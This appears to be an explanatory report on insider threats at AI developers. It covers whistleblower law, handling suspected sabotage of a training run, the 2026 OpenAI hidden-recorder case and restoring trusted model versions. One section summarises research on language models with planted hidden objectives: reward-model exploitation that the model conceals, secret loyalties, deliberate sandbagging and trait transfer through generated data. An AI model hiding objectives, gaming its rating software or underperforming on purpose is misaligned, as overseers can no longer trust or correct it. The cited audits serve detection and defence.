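Employers have good reasons to investigate leaks. A document leaked to a journalist may also reach a competitor or a foreign government, and the company often can't tell at first who sent it or what else they took. Researchers who expect their internal messages to appear in the news may stop writing honestly about a model's faults. Ignoring every leak to the press would also make it easier for a spy to pass as a whistleblower.

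Employees reply that they may be the only people outside management who know about a danger. In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring those concerns. They asked for anonymous ways to reach directors, regulators and independent experts.

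An employer and an employee can disagree about whether a disclosure was a leak. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He says he had shared a harmless document about safety with outside researchers to get their comments. He also says the company had earlier reprimanded him for sending directors a memo about its weak defences against foreign spies, and that the memo contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI denies that the concerns he raised led to his departure.

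Outsiders can't settle that dispute. But even if OpenAI is telling the truth, an employee who believes him has a reason not to report a security weakness.

### What the law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, bars frontier developers from punishing covered employees who tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic only if the potential harm is very large, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

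The Act covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It may not cover an engineer who maintains storage or a contractor who writes training exercises. Other California law protects employees more broadly if they report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law, but a dangerous decision about a model may not break any law.

Federal trade-secrets law protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected breach of the law, but not people who send the secret to a newspaper. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 to protect AI whistleblowers nationwide, but it does not appear to have become law. In the European Union, general whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

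### Keep safety disclosures away from insider investigations

A developer can investigate theft without hunting for critics if different people handle suspected theft and safety disclosures. Safety disclosures, such as a claim that managers ignored a failed test, should go to an office that reports to directors from outside the company. The security team should handle alerts and suspected theft, but it should not be able to read that office's files or search the logs to find out who has contacted the office.

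The security team might investigate a whistleblower without knowing it, or while claiming not to know. An independent lawyer should therefore have to approve any search of a named employee's messages or history. The lawyer can privately ask the disclosure office whether that person has made a report and, if so, check that the suspicion is based on something other than the report. Every search needs this review, because reviewing only the searches of whistleblowers would reveal who they were.

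The workload would be manageable. The software flagged about 54 people at the company with 5,000 staff, which would mean roughly one request a week if it assessed everyone once a year. In an emergency, the security team could restrict someone's access immediately and ask the lawyer within a day.

Someone stealing files might make a safety report to try to stop an investigation. The protection should therefore cover the report and the evidence it reasonably needs, but not everything else the person does. If an engineer sends the attorney general four pages about an ignored test, the security team should leave her alone. If she also uploads 1,000 files about chip design to a private account, the team can investigate the uploads.

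None of this will stop directors who are determined to identify a critic, because they can replace the lawyer. The company can make that harder by appointing the lawyer for a fixed term and promising to tell staff if it ends the appointment early.

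## Respond when an employee may be compromised

Suppose that on day 20 of a 60-day training run, a team rerunning one day of it discovers a setting nobody approved. The log shows that an engineer's account changed the setting on day 12. She may have been trying to damage the model, by choice or under threat. She may also have fixed a fault and forgotten to record it, or a hacker may have used her account. The company has to protect the model before it knows which is true, so it should start with reversible steps that she is unlikely to notice.

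### Six steps, and the risk of taking them too soon

| Step | Risk of waiting | Risk of moving too soon |
|---|---|---|
| Limit access quietly | The employee makes more harmful changes | A guilty employee notices and destroys evidence |
| Preserve evidence | Routine deletion removes old logs | Investigators copy private messages they don't need |
| Protect the person | A blackmailer makes another demand or hurts somebody | A visible approach tells the blackmailer that the employee has talked |
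| Bring in lawyers and police | The suspect leaves the country | The company loses control of an inquiry into what may be a mistake |
| Trace every change | Other teams build on damaged work | Investigators look only for changes that fit their first theory |
| Decide whether to trust the model | Customers use a corrupted model | The company throws away a sound one |

The first two steps should happen in the same hour. An administrator from another team can freeze the run's settings for everyone and call it routine maintenance, so that the engineer can still log in but can no longer alter the run. The administrator then copies the logs and the saved versions of the model, and takes a digital fingerprint of each copy so that the company can later prove nobody altered it.

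Investigators sometimes want to leave a suspect's access in place and watch what they do. This can make sense for suspected theft, because the next upload may reveal the buyer, but it is too risky for suspected sabotage, because the next change may go undetected.

If coercion is possible, the person who receives reports of threats should speak to the engineer before an investigator does and ask whether anyone is putting pressure on her. She needs her own lawyer, and should hear about the limited amnesty for coerced staff before she answers questions about the run. Being investigated is frightening even for innocent people, so someone who isn't investigating her should check on her regularly.

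The company's lawyers should approve the plan before any formal interview, because an interview warns the suspect. ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* reports prosecutors' claim that Linwei Ding booked a one-way ticket to Beijing soon after Google's investigator questioned him. Unlike an employer, police can search a suspect's home or private phone. But a prosecution may require the company to show the defence some of its secrets, so the company's lawyers should ask early how a court would protect them.

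Investigators should list the changes the employee made under her own name, along with changes she approved for others, accounts she opened, data she added and work by AI agents she instructed. An engineer who makes four changes and approves six every working day leaves 2,000 entries in 200 working days, so investigators can start with those that affected training data, run settings and marking software. They should also check whether she was at her computer at the time, since malware can act through an honest person's account.

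### The recorder in OpenAI's meeting room

OpenAI had to make some of these choices in autumn 2026, when its staff found a hidden recorder. Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of planting it, has pleaded not guilty and has not yet been tried. The September and 5 October entries below are allegations from the criminal complaint, as reported in The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026) and The Tribune's *FBI arrests Saudi National for allegedly installing hidden audio recorder at OpenAI*.

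| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24–30 September | Someone uses a chatbot account associated with Alfozan's wife to ask how to build, hide and remotely operate an audio recorder |
| About 28 September | Alfozan plugs a recorder wrapped in toilet paper into the back of a television in an executive meeting room |
| 30 September | OpenAI staff find it |
| 5 October | A new camera films him entering the room and apparently looking behind the television; at about this time, security staff find a similar recorder in a bag he left unattended |
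| 9 October | The FBI arrests him, and OpenAI dismisses him |
| 13 October | He appears in court on one charge, of using or trying to use a device to intercept spoken conversations |
| 19 October | Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refuses bail |
| 6 November | He pleads not guilty |
| 17 November | Judge Vince Chhabria sets the trial for 20 January 2027 |
| 24 November | Tse orders his release on a $1 million bond |

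OpenAI said it identified a particular employee by using its own AI models to work out what the device was and where it had come from. It referred the matter to the FBI. Cameras elsewhere in the building had filmed Alfozan near the room nearly a dozen times in September, although he had no authority to use the room. The room had no camera, so OpenAI installed one.

Nine days passed between the discovery and the arrest. Waiting yielded the film of 5 October, which is stronger evidence than his presence nearby. But OpenAI did not say in its statement when it identified him or whether it limited his access before the arrest.

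Waiting another week might have been too long, because Alfozan had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. Khaleej Times' *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case* (2026) reports that prosecutors pointed to Ali Alzabarah, the former Twitter engineer who left the United States before they could charge him. Alfozan's lawyers replied that he was about to start parental leave and had an interview for American citizenship in November.

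Tse refused bail in October partly because the Saudi consulate had offered to pay the whole bond, and he wondered whether Alfozan would be risking anything (Metz and Mekelburg, *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*). By the November hearing, prosecutors had told the court that they knew of no evidence of espionage, theft of trade secrets or work for a foreign government. Tse said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now" (Hindustan Times, *‘No spy story’*).

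Alfozan had to pay $500,000 of the bond, and three friends guaranteed the rest. He also had to wear an ankle monitor, keep to a curfew and stay in the Northern District of California. The charge carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段*. In late November, his lawyers planned to ask for a later trial date.

### What remains unproven, and what the case shows

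The charge against Alfozan does not involve sabotage, and as of late November prosecutors had not charged him with spying, stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. OpenAI said in October that it had no indication Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

The investigation was continuing. According to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026), prosecutors said in a filing of 23 November that the engineer's personal computer held hundreds of audio files, including dozens of recordings made at OpenAI throughout September. They also said that he appeared to have uploaded some recordings to Dropbox, and that he had a photograph of a confidential document about a partnership. At the hearing the next day, a prosecutor said his computer contained trade-secret material.

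In a defence motion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), Alfozan's lawyers wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets. They have portrayed him as an overly curious tinkerer with no worse intentions, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian summary of a Financial Times report.

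Prosecutors also say a member of the Saudi royal family urged him over WhatsApp to join a Saudi AI initiative. His lawyer says he has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government. Such an invitation would not prove that anyone asked him to record meetings, and prosecutors wrote in October that his motive might have been business, helping a foreign government, or both.

OpenAI's staff found the recorder during a routine check about two days after he allegedly installed it, Antena 3 reports. Prosecutors say he had more than 160 hours of recordings, but one recorder could have produced only about 48 hours in two days. If the dates and the total are right, most of the recording happened before that device was in place, and the check came only at the end of weeks of recording.

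Prosecutors also say he repeatedly used OpenAI's Codex tool to look for details of the company's meetings with Saudi officials. In August, such searches would have been weak grounds for suspicion, since many employees look up meetings. The searches became more useful once OpenAI had a recorder and a reason to ask who had been interested in that room.

We can learn very little from the case about how well a developer would detect sabotage. A harmful setting among hundreds of legitimate ones is harder to notice than a recorder behind a television, which plainly doesn't belong there. A company that dismisses an employee for eavesdropping should also review the changes that person made to its models, because a search for stolen files can miss files that were altered.

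### Find a version to trust

If customers are already using a suspect model, the company can switch them back to the previous version within hours, and reverse the decision if the suspicion proves wrong. It should first check that the same employee could not have altered the previous version.

An unfinished training run is harder to deal with. In the opening example, pausing the run wastes roughly $500,000 a day if the chips stand idle, so the company may as well let it continue with its settings frozen while another team examines it. Pausing is better if the chips could do other useful work or if someone might still be able to tamper with the run.

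If the fault is real, the developer has to decide how far back to go. Restarting from the copy saved just before day 12 discards nine days of training, worth $4.5 million. If the engineer gained access on day 5 and may have made other changes, the last copy she could not have affected is from day 4. Restarting there discards 16 days, worth $8 million. This costs $3.5 million more, but the developer doesn't have to trust that the log is complete. If she had access before the run began, she could have affected any of the copies.

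Investigators who don't trust the log can look for the date of a lasting change by comparing runs. They take the copy saved on day 10, train it for one day with the approved settings and see whether the result matches the original copy from day 11, allowing for normal variation. They try day 15 next if it matches and day 5 if it doesn't. By halving the range each time, they can find the date among 20 days in about five comparisons, for $2.5 million, whereas repeating every day would cost $10 million. This method can miss a change that someone made and then reversed.

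Retraining from scratch on checked data is the most thorough repair, but it costs the full $30 million. It reproduces the fault if the data is still poisoned, so people who did not work with the suspect should check where each file came from.

The company should also trace any other models trained on the damaged one's output. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) showed that a model trained to like owls could pass this preference to another model through lists of numbers that never mentioned owls. The effect generally appeared only when both models started from the same base model, which is common within one company. If the company deletes the damaged model but keeps training examples it generated, the problem might remain.

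### Search for hidden behaviour

Restoring an old copy of the model helps only if the company knows roughly when the sabotage happened. Otherwise it has to search the model for hidden behaviour. Researchers have tested how well this works through blind audits, in which one team plants a behaviour and other teams try to find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue high scores from the software that rates its answers, including by exploiting the software's supposed flaws. One supposed flaw was that the software gave recipes higher scores if they included chocolate, even where it didn't belong. They also trained the model not to reveal what it was doing. Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model.

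The three teams that could inspect the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only ask the model questions, did not. An AI developer investigating its own model would normally have the fuller access. But the teams in this experiment knew there was something to find, and the training data included documents that openly described the flaws. A careful saboteur would try not to leave such obvious clues.

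Later that year, Anthropic gave the same task to AI agents. Its *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reports that one agent found the objective in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. Combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised the rate to 42%. A report from one agent that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence, but agents are cheap enough to run many times.

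A 2026 successor, *AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, uses 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, including secret loyalties. An AI agent searches for the behaviour with different sets of tools. It did best with tools for questioning the model in many different ways, although it could also use tools for examining the model's internal workings. Models trained harder to conceal the behaviour were more difficult to audit, and results also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted it, so a saboteur could choose methods that make it harder to find.

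The UK AI Security Institute tested a case closer to simply weakening a model in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately did badly on certain tests, and another team could not reliably tell which ones. Further training on a single correct example restored the hidden ability, but it sometimes also improved models that had not been underperforming on purpose, so it was more useful as a repair than as proof of sabotage.

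A clean audit should change the company's view only as much as the audit's detection rate justifies. Suppose investigators think there is a 30% chance that the engineer planted something. If the audit would find it 75% of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance to about 10% (0.075 ÷ 0.775). With a detection rate of 13%, a clean result lowers it only to about 27%. Three successes by four teams are not enough to establish a 75% rate, especially for a kind of behaviour nobody has tested.

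The decision also depends on what the model is used for. A company might accept a 10% chance of hidden behaviour in a model that suggests recipes, but not in one that writes the training code for its successor. A company that can't afford to retrain the model can keep it away from sensitive work.

### Help from governments

Governments sometimes warn people targeted by foreign spies or criminals, but not consistently. A 2015 American directive requires intelligence agencies, with some exceptions, to warn people about threats to kill, kidnap or seriously injure them, but it does not cover attempts to recruit or seduce them. The FBI can privately brief a company about such approaches, but Jensen Huang says nobody warned him about Alice Huang. A developer that has received no warning should not assume it is safe.

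British police issue formal notices, often called Osman warnings after a 1998 court case, to people whose lives are under real and immediate threat. MI5, the domestic security service, also issues alerts about foreign interference. In November 2025 it warned members of Parliament about two LinkedIn profiles that it believed recruiters were using on behalf of Chinese intelligence. China denied this. NPSA, which is part of MI5, gives companies free advice on such approaches.

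Britain also has the National Security Act 2023, which fits a corrupted model unusually well because its definition of damage includes altering something or making it less reliable. The Act makes sabotage for a foreign power punishable by life imprisonment, but prosecutors would have to prove the foreign link and a purpose harmful to Britain.

The Trump administration has reportedly disbanded the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, a US body that investigated technology theft. The strike force began in 2023 with the FBI, Homeland Security Investigations and 14 federal prosecutors' offices, and was meant to build partnerships with companies, according to MeriTalk's *Justice, Commerce Security Leaders to Head New Tech Strike Force*.

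On 5 November 2026 the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force, which Attorney General Todd Blanche had established on 13 October. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that the new task force absorbed an AI task force announced in January and includes the FBI and the department's National Security Division. Prosecutors must notify it about AI cases when it asks, except in an emergency.

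The new task force does not directly replace the strike force. The six functions in its memorandum, listed in The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), mostly concern coordinating cases, setting priorities and advising on policy. They do not include warning or protecting targeted employees, so a developer that suspects coercion should still call the FBI.

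### Rehearse before there is a suspect

A company can rehearse a response in half a day with its security chief, a lawyer, a training engineer and someone from human resources. The organiser describes an invented employee and a suspicious change, then adds facts as the group works. After an hour, they might learn that the employee's brother has disappeared abroad, or that someone else was using her account. The suspect in one version should be the security chief, to test whether the plan works without that person.

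Part of the exercise should use real systems. With permission, an engineer can plant a harmful change in a small test model, and the organiser can record how long colleagues take to lock an account, list every related change and restore a sound copy. If listing the changes takes four days, the company has found a problem it can fix before a real case. The company should also call the emergency numbers in the plan, because the list can go out of date when people change jobs.

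In at least one rehearsal, the suspected employee should turn out to be innocent. Otherwise, participants will come to believe that a good investigation always finds a culprit.

### End an inquiry that clears someone

Brian Kelley, a CIA officer, suffered badly because investigators would not abandon a theory. In the late 1990s the FBI was looking for a Russian spy in American intelligence and settled on him. It sent a man with a foreign accent to his door to warn him that he was about to be caught and should flee. Kelley reported the visit. Investigators took his calm as a sign that he was a skilled spy, questioned his family and had him suspended. The real spy was Robert Hanssen of the FBI, who remained free until February 2001. The FBI later apologised to Kelley, who returned to work.

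Suspecting the wrong person harmed Kelley and protected Hanssen. A company can reduce this danger by having investigators write down at the start of a case what evidence would clear the employee. An independent lawyer can review it every 30 days and close it unless there is a good reason to continue.

When an inquiry clears someone, the company should restore their access that day and tell them in writing that they were cleared. It should correct any pay or promotion they lost, and make sure the monitoring software doesn't count the old inquiry as a warning sign. The lawyer can keep a sealed record in case of a legal dispute. If investigators read the employee's private messages, the company should normally tell them, even if they didn't notice. Otherwise they may hear it from a colleague and not believe anyone who says they were cleared.

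Some inquiries will end without an answer, and the company should then say so. If it keeps the employee away from training runs for a time, it should maintain their pay and set a date to reconsider the restriction.

### What to tell colleagues

During an inquiry, colleagues need facts about the model much more than facts about the suspect. A useful message might read: "The run has used a wrong setting since day 12. Please don't use its results until Friday." That protects their work without suggesting who changed the setting or why. Only people working on the inquiry should know the employee's name.

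If the employee's absence becomes obvious, their manager can say that the company doesn't discuss individual staff and that nobody should draw conclusions. The company should not invent an illness, because colleagues who discover the lie will doubt the next explanation too.

Staff will read about an arrest in the news, so the company should tell them what the charge is, what the employee denies and whether their own work is affected. Alfozan was OpenAI's only Saudi employee, according to Antena 3. But if a company has other employees from the arrested person's country, managers should make clear that they are not under suspicion before anyone has to ask.
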